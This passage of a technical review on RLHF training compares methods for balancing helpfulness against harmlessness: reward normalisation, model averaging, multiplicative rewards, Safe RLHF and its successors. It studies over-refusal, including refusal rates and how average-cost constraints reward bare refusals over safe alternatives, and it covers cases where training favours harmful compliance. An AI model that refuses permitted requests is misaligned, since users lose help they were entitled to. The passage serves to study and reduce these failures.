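The weights in the formula apply to whatever units the reward models happen to use. If one reward varies ten times as much as the other, equal weights give it about ten times the influence. The effect is easiest to see in Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a reinforcement learning algorithm that samples several responses to each prompt and compares them with one another. Each response gets an advantage, which determines how strongly training raises or lowers its probability. If $R_j$ is the weighted reward of response $j$, and $\mu_R$ and $\sigma_R$ are the mean and standard deviation of these rewards in the group, then

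$$A_j = \frac{R_j - \mu_R}{\sigma_R} = \sum_k \frac{w_k\,\sigma_k}{\sigma_R}\, z_{k,j}.$$

Here $\sigma_k$ is the standard deviation of reward $k$ within the group, and $z_{k,j}$ is how many standard deviations response $j$ lies above the mean. The effective weight of a reward is therefore $w_k \sigma_k$, which can change from prompt to prompt. In a group of the three example responses, the standard deviation of harmlessness is 2.2 times that of helpfulness, so equal nominal weights give harmlessness 2.2 times the influence.

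Combining rewards with different scales can distort training badly. *Two is better than one* (2026) combined a voting reward between 0 and 1 with a measure of the model's certainty that had a different scale. Adding the two before normalising let the certainty reward dominate the gradient by about a factor of ten. *Multi-Stakeholder LLM Alignment* (2026) cites a similar finding by Ichihara and colleagues (2025) that GRPO with several objectives disproportionately optimises the reward with the higher variance.

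One remedy is to normalise each reward separately within the group before adding them. Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *GDPO*, argue that this also preserves information. Suppose a group has two responses and two rewards that can each be 0 or 1. If the first response earns neither reward, GRPO gives the second an advantage of 0.71 whether it earns one reward or both. Separate normalisation gives it 0.71 for one reward and 1.41 for both. *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (2026) makes the more general point that, with two responses, dividing by the standard deviation leaves only the sign of the difference between their rewards.

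Separate normalisation also discards information that can matter for safety. With two responses, it keeps which one scored higher on each objective but not by how much. In the earlier home-address example, supplying the address gained 10 points of helpfulness and lost 45 of harmlessness. Separate normalisation turns these differences into +1.41 and −1.41, which cancel under equal weights, so training gets no signal from the pair. Adding the raw scores would have favoured the refusal by 35 points.

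Larger groups have a milder version of the problem. With equal weights on the raw rewards, the safe alternative ranks first among the three example responses, refusal second and compliance last. When each reward is normalised separately, the advantages are 0.56 for the safe alternative, −0.38 for refusal and −0.18 for compliance, so compliance ranks above refusal. Compliance was so harmful that it greatly increased the standard deviation of the harmlessness rewards, and dividing by that standard deviation removed the severity of the harm.

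Liu and colleagues also claim that separate normalisation recovers a training signal from some groups in which every response has the same total. Their example has three responses with rewards of (1, 1, 0) on one criterion and (0, 0, 1) on the other. The separate advantages are non-zero, but they are exact opposites, so they cancel when added with equal weights. The same happens whenever two rewards have a constant sum across a group. *BalCapRL* (2026), a study of image captioning, proves the narrower claim that summing first gives the same advantage to any two responses in a group with the same weighted total, while separate normalisation generally doesn't. But if the weights reflect what the developer wants, responses with equal totals should get equal advantages.

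Normalisation can also amplify trivial differences. *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel* (2026) studied agents on long tasks. When every attempt in a group failed, only a tiny extra reward varied between attempts, and dividing by the standard deviation amplified it into a full-strength signal. Something similar could happen with several almost identical refusals, whose small differences in harmlessness score may mean nothing. Subtracting only the mean avoided the damage in that study. But in Liu and colleagues' tests with a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, dropping the standard deviation from GRPO left the model unable to produce correctly formatted tool calls.

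Their own method did better on most of their tests, which covered tool use, maths and coding but not harmlessness. The maths experiments rewarded correct answers and responses of at most 4,000 tokens. After training with separate normalisation, DeepSeek-R1-7B answered 53.1% of the AIME competition problems correctly, and 0.2% of its responses exceeded the limit. After GRPO, the figures were 50.2% and 2.1%. Before training, its accuracy was 55.4%, but 86% of its responses were too long.

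The same experiments show that a small change in weights may do very little. Halving the weight on length changed the share of overlong responses on AIME by no more than 1.3 percentage points, and only a weight of 0.25 had a clear effect. Liu and colleagues attribute this to length being much easier to improve than accuracy. The models quickly learned to keep their responses short, while accuracy dropped at first. Harmlessness may behave the same way, since refusal is also easy to learn. If so, modestly reducing its weight might not reduce over-refusal much.

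Normalisation cannot correct a reward model that measures the wrong thing, and the result still depends on the chosen weights, as *CorrGRPO* (2026) acknowledges.

### Averaging trained models

Developers can postpone the choice of weights by training one model for each goal and averaging the parameters afterwards. There is a theoretical reason to expect this to work. If $\pi_{\text{help}}$ and $\pi_{\text{harm}}$ are the best policies for each reward alone, with the same reference model and $\beta$, then

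$$\pi_{\text{help}}^{\,w_{\text{help}}}\;\pi_{\text{harm}}^{\,w_{\text{harm}}} \;\propto\; \pi_{\text{ref}}\, \exp\!\left(\frac{w_{\text{help}}\, r_{\text{help}} + w_{\text{harm}}\, r_{\text{harm}}}{\beta}\right).$$

If we average the two models' log-probabilities and renormalise over whole responses, we therefore get exactly the policy that training on the weighted rewards would have produced. Averaging their parameters gives the same result only if the log-probabilities change roughly linearly with the parameters, which is plausible for small changes but not guaranteed.

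*Adaptive Helpfulness-Harmlessness Alignment with Preference Vectors* describes a variation on this idea. The researchers trained four models with DPO from the same starting point: one to be helpful, one to be harmless, and two on the same pairs with the labels swapped. Subtracting the unhelpful model's parameters from the helpful model's gives a helpfulness vector $\phi_{\text{help}}$, and the other two models give $\phi_{\text{harm}}$. The final model is

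$$\theta = \theta_{\text{base}} + \eta_{\text{help}}\,\phi_{\text{help}} + \eta_{\text{harm}}\,\phi_{\text{harm}}.$$

Changing the two coefficients takes seconds and needs no further training. The table shows results for Llama-3.1-8B with both coefficients set to 1. GPT-4o gave the first two scores, and the last column shows the share of harmless factual questions that the model refused. Reward Soup, an earlier method, averages models trained separately on each reward with PPO.

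| Method | Helpfulness | Harmlessness | Refusals (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward Soup | 5.81 | 8.60 | 18.9 |
| Safe RLHF | 5.94 | 8.44 | 21.2 |
| Preference vectors | 6.09 | 8.04 | 10.1 |

Preference vectors produced the most helpful model, with the fewest refusals but the lowest harmlessness. In human ratings, its win rate on helpfulness was also higher, at 78% compared with 38% for Reward Soup and 32% for Safe RLHF, while its win rate on harmlessness was slightly lower than theirs.

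Most of the difference in refusals may come from DPO, since both competing methods used PPO. When the researchers built the vectors from PPO models instead, the refusal rate on Llama-3.1-8B rose from 10.1% to 69.8%. Averaging parameters doesn't prevent over-refusal if the averaged models already refuse too often.

The role of the swapped-label models is also uncertain. Adding them to the helpful and harmless models raised the harmlessness score on a separate reward model from 1.27 to 3.25, but part of this gain may come from moving further from the base model. The changes made by the helpful and unhelpful models had a cosine of −0.71, so if they were equally long, subtracting one from the other gives a vector about 1.85 times as long as either one.

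Cohere mixed objectives at several points while training Command A, its 111-billion-parameter model, in 2025. It trained separate expert models for areas such as coding and safety, then averaged their parameters using weights it chose by hand. Raising an expert's weight usually improved performance in that expert's area, but the losses in other areas were much harder to predict.

To train the safety expert, Cohere split the data into examples that the model should refuse and examples that it should answer, including harmless requests worded like dangerous ones. In the preference stage, it gave equal weight to a preference loss on helpfulness pairs and a supervised loss on safety examples. Cohere found that preference tuning was crucial for limiting over-refusal but less efficient than supervised training at making the model safer. The biggest improvement in the balance came after the averaging,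 in a final round of supervised, preference and reinforcement learning, so the averaging weights determined only part of the final balance.

### Multiplying the scores

A weighted sum lets a high score on one goal make up for a very low score on the other. *RVPO* (2026) calls a related problem "constraint neglect" and penalises responses whose scores differ widely between criteria. With up to 17 criteria, this improved results on HealthBench, a benchmark of health conversations, compared with normalising each criterion's scores separately.

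In their maths experiments, Liu and colleagues used a stricter rule that gave the length reward only to correct responses. With separate normalisation, accuracy on AIME rose from 53.1% to 57.7%, while the share of overlong responses rose from 0.2% to 12.3%. The stricter rule had a much larger effect than halving the length reward's weight.

OpenAI's safe-completion training, which the company used for GPT-5, applies a similar idea to safety. For each response, one reward model gives a helpfulness score $h$ and another gives a safety score $s$, both between 0 and 1. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* combines them by multiplication:

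$$r = h \cdot s.$$

Suppose a bare refusal has helpfulness $h = 0.2$ and safety $s = 1$, a safe alternative has 0.6 and 1, and harmful compliance has 1 and 0. The products are 0.2, 0.6 and 0, so the safe alternative scores highest. A weighted sum with 0.8 on helpfulness and 0.2 on safety would give 0.36, 0.68 and 0.80, so harmful compliance would score highest. With the product, a response with a safety score of zero scores zero however helpful it is, and a safe but useless response also scores low. Increasing helpfulness by 0.1 raises the product by $0.1s$, so the effective weight on helpfulness depends on how safe the response is.

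The product depends heavily on accurate scores near zero. If the safety model gave the harmful response 0.3 instead of 0, that response's reward would be 0.3, higher than the bare refusal's 0.2. Training would then favour compliance over refusal until the model learned to produce safe alternatives. Giving clear, constructive refusals a higher helpfulness score, as OpenAI's helpfulness model does, reduces this risk.

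OpenAI motivates safe-completion training with the example of a request for the technical details of igniting a pyrotechnic charge. Its o3 model, trained on when to refuse, fully answered a neutrally worded version but refused a more suspicious one that asked for the same information. Safe-completion training bases the reward on what the response contains, so a harmless-looking prompt doesn't make a dangerous answer acceptable.

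OpenAI tested the approach by training two versions of a model similar to o4-mini that differed only in their safety training. It compared them on about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT, with four responses to each. The safe-completion version was safer on prompts that could have either legitimate or harmful uses, and about as safe on clearly benign and clearly malicious ones. Its safe responses were also more helpful. These results support the method as a whole but don't isolate the effect of multiplication, because the supervised stage also changed to teach the model to choose between a direct answer, a partial safe answer and a refusal with alternatives.

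## How does a safety constraint such as Safe RLHF change the balance during training?

A developer who uses fixed weights has to decide in advance how much helpfulness a given amount of harm is worth. With Safe RLHF, the developer instead sets a limit on harm, and training maximises helpfulness while trying to keep the average harm score below that limit. The weight on harm is a Lagrange multiplier, which rises while the average is above the limit and falls while it is below. Dai and colleagues developed the method on Alpaca-7B, a version of LLaMA-7B fine-tuned on 52,000 instruction-following examples.

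### Separate labels and separate models

Annotators first check each response against 14 categories of harm, such as privacy violations and financial crime, and label it safe only if it poses no risk in any of them. They then rank pairs of responses separately for helpfulness and harmlessness. A pair can therefore have a harmlessness ranking even when both responses are safe or both are unsafe.

Separating the criteria made the annotators more consistent. They agreed with one another on 69.00% of helpfulness rankings and 66.53% of safety rankings, compared with 61.65% when they gave a single overall preference. In spot checks, the researchers approved at least 90% of the separate labels but under 80% of the overall ones. Annotators found the separation hard to understand at first, so the team wrote two guides for them. The team also screened candidates with an entry test, which only 70 of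 about 200 passed.

When Dai and colleagues trained a model with ordinary PPO on the overall preferences, helpfulness improved notably, but harmlessness improved much less than with Safe RLHF. The two approaches differ in both labels and training method, so we can't attribute the difference in results to the labels alone.

The helpfulness rankings train an ordinary reward model $R$. The harmlessness rankings and the safety labels together train the cost model $C$. Let $y_+$ be the more harmful response in a pair and $y_-$ the less harmful one, and let $s$ be +1 for a response labelled unsafe and −1 for one labelled safe. The loss is

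$$\mathcal{L}_C = -\mathbb{E}\big[\log\sigma(C(y_+) - C(y_-))\big] - \mathbb{E}\big[\log\sigma(s_+ C(y_+)) + \log\sigma(s_- C(y_-))\big].$$

The first term is the usual Bradley-Terry ranking loss. The second treats the cost as the log-odds that a response is unsafe. This fixes the zero of the scale, so a cost of 0 means a 50% chance that the response is unsafe, and −2 means about 12%. The ranking term matters too. Training was much less effective at improving harmlessness when it used a plain safety classifier's output as the cost.

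A cost model trained on all three rounds of the experiment was tested on held-out data from the same rounds. It identified the more harmful response in 70% of pairs and correctly classified 86% of responses as safe or unsafe, so about one response in seven received a cost with the wrong sign.

### A limit on average cost

Dai and colleagues originally wanted every response to every prompt to have a cost of at most zero. Reinforcement learning can't easily guarantee that, so they limited the average instead:

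$$\max_\theta J_R(\theta) \quad \text{subject to} \quad J_C(\theta) \le 0, \qquad J_R = \mathbb{E}[R], \quad J_C = \mathbb{E}[C] + d.$$

The threshold for the average cost is $-d$, and $J_C$ is the violation, or how far the average lies above the threshold. With $d = 3$, a model with an average cost of −1 violates the constraint by 2 points. The Lagrangian method turns this into a problem without a constraint,

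$$\min_\theta \max_{\lambda \ge 0} \big[-J_R(\theta) + \lambda J_C(\theta)\big],$$

in which the multiplier $\lambda$ sets how many points of helpfulness a point of cost is worth.

In the scored responses from the start, supplying the senator's purported address gained about 10 points of helpfulness over a refusal and added 45 points of cost, so $R - \lambda C$ favours it only if $\lambda$ is below about 0.22. The safe alternative to building a phishing site gained about 17 points of helpfulness over the bare refusal and added 6 points of cost, so it scores higher until $\lambda$ reaches about 2.7. A multiplier $\lambda$ between these values favours refusing to give the address and offering the safe alternative to phishing. Above 2.7, training would favour the bare refusal of the phishing request.

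In *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation*, Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026) describe the best multiplier as a "shadow price" for harmfulness. They assume that the policy can be any probability distribution over responses and that some policy has an average cost strictly below the threshold. The best policy for a given multiplier $\lambda$ then has the same form as the one for weighted rewards, with $R - \lambda C$ in place of the weighted sum. Its average cost never rises as $\lambda$ rises. If the policy for $\lambda = 0$ is too harmful, raising $\lambda$ until the average cost equals the threshold solves the constrained problem.

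The solution is therefore also the best policy for some fixed weighting of reward and cost, so in theory a constraint can't achieve better trade-offs than fixed weights can. It only lets the developer specify how much harm to allow and leaves the algorithm to find the weight.

### How the multiplier moves

Safe RLHF alternates between updating the model and updating the multiplier. To update the model, PPO changes its parameters roughly in the direction

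$$\frac{1}{1+\lambda}\big(\nabla J_R - \lambda \nabla J_C\big).$$

Dividing by $1+\lambda$ makes the two weights add up to 1, so a large multiplier shifts the balance without enlarging the whole update. Dai and colleagues also split the reference-model penalty equally between the reward and the cost, so after the division the penalty's strength is $\beta/2$ whatever the multiplier.

The rule for the multiplier is

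$$\ln \lambda_{k+1} = \ln \lambda_k + \alpha\, \lambda_k\, J_C(\theta_k),$$

where $\alpha$ is a learning rate and a moving average of recent costs supplies the estimate of $J_C$. Updating the logarithm keeps $\lambda$ positive.

Suppose $\lambda = 1$, $\alpha = 0.01$ and the violation is +5. Then $\ln \lambda$ rises from 0 to 0.05, so $\lambda$ becomes $e^{0.05} = 1.051$. The cost term's share of the total weight, $\lambda/(1+\lambda)$, rises from 0.500 to 0.512. The table continues the example. The violation stays at +5 for ten updates, and then the average cost drops to 2 points below the threshold.

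| Updates completed | Violation | Multiplier | Cost term's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 1.000 | 0.500 |
| 1 | +5 | 1.051 | 0.512 |
| 5 | +5 | 1.321 | 0.569 |
| 10 | +5 | 1.937 | 0.660 |
| 11 | −2 | 1.864 | 0.651 |
| 20 | −2 | 1.390 | 0.582 |
| 34 | −2 | 0.997 | 0.499 |

The pattern is easier to see in $1/\lambda$, which changes by about $-\alpha J_C$ per update. Ten updates at $J_C = +5$ lower it by about 0.5, and it then takes about 24 updates at $J_C = -2$ to return to its starting value.

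The multiplier therefore lags behind the model, and the moving average adds to the delay. The multiplier peaks when the model first meets the limit, then keeps pushing costs down for some time. Once the multiplier has fallen far enough, the reward can pull costs back over the limit, so costs and multiplier may oscillate.

The multiplier's starting value also affects how quickly it responds. If the violation in the example had stayed at +5, the multiplier would have passed 2.7 after 14 updates and 15 after 20, well into the range where bare refusals beat safe alternatives. If it had started at 0.1 instead of 1, it would have needed about 180 updates at the same violation just to reach 1. A long period of safe behaviour can therefore leave the method slow to react when the model violates the constraint again.

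Theory gives only limited grounds for expecting training not to oscillate. *Robust General Utility for Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) proves that an alternating method similar to Safe RLHF's converges to a stationary point if the inner maximisation is strongly concave. Safe RLHF's Lagrangian is linear in $\lambda$, so it doesn't meet that condition.

One way to avoid the lag is to find the multiplier $\lambda$ before using it. Because average cost never rises with $\lambda$, Chittepu and colleagues can estimate the right value by binary search, using a frozen model's responses to a small set of prompts. They then use $R - \lambda C$ to pick the best of several responses from the same model. This improved the balance between helpfulness and harmlessness and performed nearly as well as methods that fine-tune the model, but the estimate of $\lambda$ may be wrong if users'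 prompts differ from those in the set.

Safe RLHF also doesn't use the angle between the gradients to set the multiplier. In the earlier two-dimensional example, with gradients of $(2, 0)$ for helpfulness and $(-3, 4)$ for harmlessness, a small weighted step improves both objectives only if $\lambda$ is between 0.24 and 0.67. If $\lambda$ starts at 1, training reduces helpfulness until $\lambda$ drops below 0.67. If $\lambda$ later falls below 0.24, training reduces harmlessness instead. Safe RLHF changes which objective gets worse over the course of training, but it doesn't remove the conflict.

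### Three rounds on Alpaca-7B

Dai and colleagues ran the procedure three times. In each round, they collected new responses and labels, trained new reward and cost models, and trained the language model against them. The resulting language model became the reference model for the next round.

Crowdworkers labelled 53.08% of Alpaca-7B's responses to the evaluation prompts harmful before the first round of training, and 2.45% after the third. The researchers also compared the models in pairs and fitted Elo scores, in which the difference between two scores predicts how often one model beats the other. According to human raters, the final model gained 364 points on helpfulness, which predicts that it will win about 89% of comparisons with the original, and 238 on harmlessness, which predicts about 80%. GPT-4 put the gains at 245 on helpfulness and 268 on harmlessness.

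Responses moved mainly towards lower cost in the first two rounds, then towards higher reward in the third, when most of them remained harmless. Dai and colleagues attribute this shift to the multiplier, which made training preserve the model's harmlessness rather than increase it once the model was safe enough.

That explanation is plausible, but several other things changed between rounds.

| Setting | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
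|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold for average cost | 0 | −3 | −3 |
| Starting multiplier | 1 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Multiplier learning rate $\alpha$ | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| Coefficient of a supervised loss on the Alpaca data | 8 | 2 | 1 |
| New prompts from red-teaming | No | Yes | Yes |

From the second round, the researchers red-teamed the latest model, trying to provoke harmful responses, and added the kinds of prompts that had worked. At the start of every round, they also adjusted the mix of ordinary prompts, solved safety prompts and unsolved ones. The supervised loss held the model close to its original Alpaca answers, so reducing its coefficient from 8 to 1 could by itself have left more room for rewards to rise. Even the two thresholds of −3 aren't strictly comparable, because each round had a new cost model.

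The multiplier's changes within the first round are better evidence, since these settings stayed fixed. Dai and colleagues report that the multiplier shrank once the model satisfied the constraint. This confirms that the rule works as designed, but it doesn't establish how much of the later rise in rewards came from the rule.

Some of the first model's failures suggest that it learned to phrase a refusal before it learned to withhold harmful content. When asked about the ideal murder weapon, it said it couldn't answer, discussed which weapons might suit, and then declined again. The third-round model refused without giving such advice. The first model's behavior resembles the crude early refusals seen in other training runs, although here the model was too permissive.

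### Seven fixed weights

To test whether the changing multiplier mattered, Dai and colleagues trained models on a fixed combination $R - \nu C$, with the weight $\nu$ set to 0.01, 0.5, 1, 2, 5, 10 or 100. GPT-4 compared each model's responses with Alpaca-7B's on helpfulness and harmlessness. Weights of 0.5 or less and 5 or more improved one objective too much at the other's expense. Weights of 1 and 2 gave a better balance but still did worse than Safe RLHF.

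This seems to contradict the theoretical result that some fixed weight is just as good. One explanation is that the best weight lay between the values tested. Another is that PPO stops well short of the best policy, so the order in which the model learns things affects the final policy. A high multiplier early and a lower one later might then produce a better model than any constant weight. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations because it didn't include a run with the multiplier fixed at the value Safe RLHF eventually reached.

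In practice, a developer can run Safe RLHF once instead of training a separate model for each weighting of helpfulness against harmlessness, but must still choose the threshold, the starting multiplier and the multiplier's learning rate.

### Harmful responses behind a safe average

Suppose a model answers 100 prompts, 90 of them with a cost of −5 and 10 with a cost of +20. The average is

$$\frac{90 \times (-5) + 10 \times 20}{100} = -2.5,$$

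so the model passes a threshold of 0 while giving clearly harmful answers to a tenth of the prompts. It fails a threshold of −3. But it could pass that as well by lowering the 90 safe costs from −5 to −5.6, without improving a single harmful answer. For instance, it could replace safe alternatives with bare refusals. The constraint gives the same credit for a point of cost wherever the model saves it, so it can encourage unnecessary caution on some prompts while tolerating harm on others.

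The same thing can happen on a single prompt, as in the earlier example of a refusal, a safe alternative and full compliance, with $\beta = 1$ and the cost equal to the negative of the harmlessness reward. A multiplier of about 0.24 brings the average cost to zero, yet the model still complies 45% of the time. Lowering the threshold to −1 raises the multiplier to about 0.60 and cuts compliance to 18%. A stricter threshold helps, but the developer can't tell from the threshold how often the model will give harmful responses.

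Peng, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization*, call this problem "safety compensation". In one experiment, they started from a model whose average cost was already below the limit even though nearly half of its responses were unsafe. Further training under the average constraint didn't make it safer.

Their method, RePO, replaces each cost with $\max(C, 0)$ before averaging. Safe responses then count as zero and can't offset harmful ones. In the example with 100 prompts, the average becomes +2.0 instead of −2.5, so the penalty stays on. RePO divides each training batch into safe and unsafe responses. Safe responses affect the update only through their reward, so the model gains nothing by making them more cautious. Unsafe responses contribute both reward and cost, divided by $1+\lambda$ as in Safe RLHF.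 In the experiment above, this reduced the number of unsafe responses. Peng and colleagues tested RePO on Alpaca-7B and Llama-3.2-3B.

If safe responses earn no credit, the average cost can't be negative, so under the usual rule for a Lagrange multiplier, $\lambda$ could rise or stay the same but never fall. A single unsafe response would keep it rising, and so would a safe response that the cost model wrongly scored above zero. The method therefore needs a more accurate cost model near the boundary, or a cap on $\lambda$.

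### Confidence in the average

Even the average is only an estimate from a sample of responses. Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints*, address this with a method called HC-RLHF. They set aside some prompts and train on the rest under a stricter constraint,

$$\text{mean cost} + K \times \text{standard deviation} \le \tau,$$

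where $\tau$ is the threshold and $K$ depends on the desired confidence and the sample sizes. They then test the trained model on the prompts they set aside. For $\tau = 0$, the test computes an upper confidence bound on the mean cost and accepts the model only if the bound is at most zero. Otherwise the algorithm returns "No Solution Found", and the developer can fall back on the original model. Under the assumptions of the test, the probability of returning a model with an average cost above the threshold is at most $\delta$, which the developer chooses.

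The bound still applies to the average. For the 100 prompts above, the standard deviation is about 7.5, so the 90% upper bound is about $-2.5 + 1.0 = -1.5$, and the model passes despite its ten harmful answers. The training constraint is more demanding because it penalises spread. With a batch of 64 and 4,000 prompts set aside, $K$ would be about 0.69 and the left-hand side about +2.7, which clearly violates the constraint. But this protection shrinks as batches grow, because it comes from the uncertainty of small batches.

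A more basic problem is that a cost below zero doesn't necessarily mean a response is safe, because HC-RLHF trains its cost model only on rankings and drops the extra terms that tie zero to the boundary between safe and unsafe. The guarantee applies to the cost model's scores, which are less closely linked to actual harm without those terms. The guarantee also assumes that users' prompts come from the same distribution as the training prompts, which Chittepu and colleagues note may not hold as people find new ways to phrase harmful requests.

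Their experiments used models with 1.5 to 3 billion parameters. With Qwen2-1.5B, a threshold of 0 and $\delta = 0.1$, the algorithm returned no unsafe model in 30 trials. This is only just enough to support the guarantee, since 30 trials without a failure are compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 10%. Every candidate passed the safety test, so the trials did not show whether the test would reject an unsafe one.

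On Llama-3.2-3B, HC-RLHF met all five thresholds tested (0, −4, −7, −9 and −12), while Safe RLHF missed the last two, with one run per threshold. On 100 test prompts, GPT-4 preferred HC-RLHF's responses for helpfulness in 55% of cases and Safe RLHF's in 30%. For harmlessness, it preferred HC-RLHF's in 46% and Safe RLHF's in 29%. The rest were ties. HC-RLHF therefore improved safety without obviously reducing helpfulness, at least according to GPT-4.

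### Limits on the worst responses

Another option is to constrain the distribution of costs. Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation*, sort the costs of the trained model and of the reference model from lowest to highest and compare them at each quantile. If $Q_\theta(q)$ and $Q_{\text{ref}}(q)$ are the two costs at quantile $q$, their constraint is

$$\int_0^1 \max\big(Q_{\text{ref}}(q) - Q_\theta(q),\, 0\big)\,dq \ge \kappa.$$

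The trained model has to beat the reference model by a total of at least $\kappa$. Ideally, it would have lower costs at every quantile (first-order stochastic dominance).

The formula as written doesn't enforce that ideal, because it counts improvements and ignores deterioration. Suppose the reference model has 90 responses at −1 and 10 at +10, while the trained model, as before, has 90 at −5 and 10 at +20. The improvement at the safe end contributes $0.9 \times 4 = 3.6$ and the doubling of the worst costs contributes nothing, so the trained model would satisfy $\kappa = 3$.

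Weighting the quantiles can prevent this. If all the weight falls on the worst tenth of responses, the trained model scores zero in this example and fails. A developer can choose weights between these extremes, perhaps concentrating them on the worst responses for a medical assistant and spreading them more evenly for a general one. On BeaverTails, models trained this way were more harmless than those trained with Safe RLHF and remained competitive on helpfulness. They were also more robust on HarmBench, whose requests come from outside the training distribution.

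### A fixed penalty

Pandit, Ganguly and colleagues (2025), in *Certifiable Safe RLHF*, object to updating the multiplier at all. The theory behind the Lagrangian method typically guarantees the constraint only on average over many iterations, they argue, and developers can't sensibly average the parameters of a large network to obtain one model with that property. Their method, CS-RLHF, keeps $\lambda$ fixed and maximises

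$$J_R(\theta) - \lambda \max\big(J_C(\theta),\, 0\big).$$

The penalty applies in full while the average cost is above the limit and disappears once the average is below it. There is no multiplier that could lag behind changes in the model. But the weight on cost jumps between $\lambda$ and zero at the limit, so updates may alternate between reducing cost and raising reward.

A large enough fixed $\lambda$ keeps the violation within a chosen limit. The best model for the penalised objective must score at least as well on it as the best model that satisfies the constraint. Its penalty therefore can't exceed the helpfulness it gains over that model, which is at most the full range of the reward. If rewards range over 10 points and the developer will tolerate a violation of 0.1, a $\lambda$ of 100 is enough. (The theorem in the paper uses the reward's largest absolute value instead of its range,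 which suffices only if all rewards have the same sign.) The bound assumes that training finds the best model, and in practice Pandit and colleagues use a moderate $\lambda$ without calculating it.

CS-RLHF still has the averaging problem. It averages the costs before applying the maximum, so the example with 100 prompts has a violation of $\max(-2.5, 0) = 0$ and receives no penalty. RePO applies the maximum to each response before averaging, which gives a violation of 2.0. Pandit and colleagues acknowledge that their objective enforces safety only in expectation, but they argue that a constraint on every response would make training brittle.

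They also replace the cost model, because they think Safe RLHF's version reacts to alarming words and can score safe responses as unsafe. They argue that $k$ responses to a prompt give $k(k-1)/2$ rankings but only $k$ safety labels, so the rankings should increasingly dominate as $k$ grows. But in the loss that Dai and colleagues describe, every pair contributes one ranking and two labels, so the ratio is the same for any number of responses. If the scores for one prompt could take any values, and the labels agreed with the rankings, this loss would never push a safe response's score above zero. A real network can still score safe responses as unsafe, but the number of rankings doesn't explain why.

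The replacement is a classifier that they fine-tuned from Llama-2-7B-chat on 2,500 labelled examples. They compared it with Safe RLHF's cost model on a Safe RLHF model's responses to 1,000 prompts. The classifier passed 786 responses as safe, and human experts agreed on 714 of them. Safe RLHF's cost model passed only 94, and the experts agreed on 86. It clearly missed many safe responses, but the gap is suspiciously large, since Safe RLHF trains the model to get low scores from this kind of cost model. Different prompts or a mismatch in the threshold may explain part of the gap.

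Human raters preferred CS-RLHF to Safe RLHF 54% of the time on helpfulness and 59% on harmlessness, counting ties as half, over 1,172 comparisons. On 120 jailbreak prompts, which disguise a harmful request to get past a model's safety training, CS-RLHF gave 106 safe responses and Safe RLHF gave 22, as scored by CS-RLHF's own cost model. That scoring favours CS-RLHF, which was trained against the same cost model. The two methods differ in both cost model and penalty in all these comparisons, so the improvement may have little to do with keeping $\lambda$ fixed.

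### Constraints in DPO

*Enhancing LLM Safety via Constrained Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) applies the same limit on expected cost to DPO. At a fixed $\lambda$, the best policy has the same form as in ordinary DPO, with $R - \lambda C$ as the reward. A developer can score both responses in a pair with this combined reward, label the higher-scoring one as preferred, and train with the usual DPO loss.

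The multiplier then determines the labels. In the home-address example, the label favours supplying the address if $\lambda$ is below about 0.22 and refusing if it is above. Raising $\lambda$ slightly leaves most labels unchanged but reverses those on pairs near their tipping point. DPO trains on existing pairs, so it doesn't measure the average cost of the model's own responses. To check whether the model meets the limit and adjust $\lambda$, the developer has to sample new responses and score them, which gives up some of DPO's simplicity.

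Other methods avoid updating a multiplier during training. SACPO, by Wachi and colleagues (2024), applies DPO in steps, and SafeDPO, by Kim and colleagues (2025), turns the constrained problem into a form of supervised learning. In Pandit and colleagues' human evaluation, CS-RLHF won 52% of harmlessness comparisons against SACPO and 59% against Safe RLHF. On helpfulness, it won 60% against SACPO and 54% against Safe RLHF. This indirect comparison suggests that SACPO was safer than Safe RLHF in that test but less helpful.

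## Does it matter which objective is trained first?

Developers often train for one goal and add the other later, because new preference data arrive when a model already exists and starting again is expensive. The later stage starts from the model the earlier stage produced and usually uses it as the reference model, but the later stage's data contain nothing about the earlier goal.

Changing the reference model has a large effect in theory. Suppose that a model trains on objective $A$ and then on $B$, that each stage reaches the best policy for its reward, and that $\beta$ is the same in both. The closed form behind DPO then gives

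$$\pi_{A} \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}\, e^{r_A/\beta}, \qquad \pi_{AB} \propto \pi_{A}\, e^{r_B/\beta} \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}\, e^{(r_A + r_B)/\beta}.$$

The result is symmetric in $A$ and $B$, so the order makes no difference. Joint training on the sum of the two rewards would produce the same result. If the later stage kept the original reference model instead, its best policy would be $\pi_{\text{ref}}\, e^{r_B/\beta}$, which does not depend on the earlier stage.

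The table applies this to the earlier example of a refusal, a safe alternative and full compliance, with $\beta = 1$.

| Training | Refusal | Safe alternative | Compliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmlessness only | 0.62 | 0.37 | 0.01 |
| Helpfulness only | 0.09 | 0.24 | 0.67 |
| Both in either order, with an updated reference | 0.36 | 0.59 | 0.05 |
| Harmlessness, then helpfulness, with the original reference | 0.09 | 0.24 | 0.67 |

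Real training departs from this ideal because it stops early and usually uses different prompts for the two objectives. The outcome therefore depends on how training on each objective generalizes to prompts outside its own data. If helpfulness training makes a model more willing to answer everything, there are no harmlessness pairs in that stage to counteract the change. The reference model offers limited protection because the DPO loss compares it with the model being trained only on the pairs in the current dataset.

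In *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) described an early pipeline that started from a helpful-only model and avoided this problem by keeping data for both goals throughout. They gave the helpful-only model about 183,000 prompts meant to provoke harm, and had it criticise and revise its own answers according to written principles. They then fine-tuned a pretrained model, rather than the helpful-only model, on these revisions and on the helpful-only model's answers to ordinary requests. In the reinforcement learning stage, the preference model learned from human labels for helpfulness and AI labels for harmlessness.

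Crowdworkers judged the resulting 52-billion-parameter models less harmful at a given level of helpfulness than models trained on human labels for both goals. The new models were also almost never evasive, although the raters were told to prefer non-evasive answers when two responses were equally harmless. The experiment didn't include a run in the opposite order, so it can't show whether starting from helpfulness was an advantage.

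### Both orders on the same preference pairs

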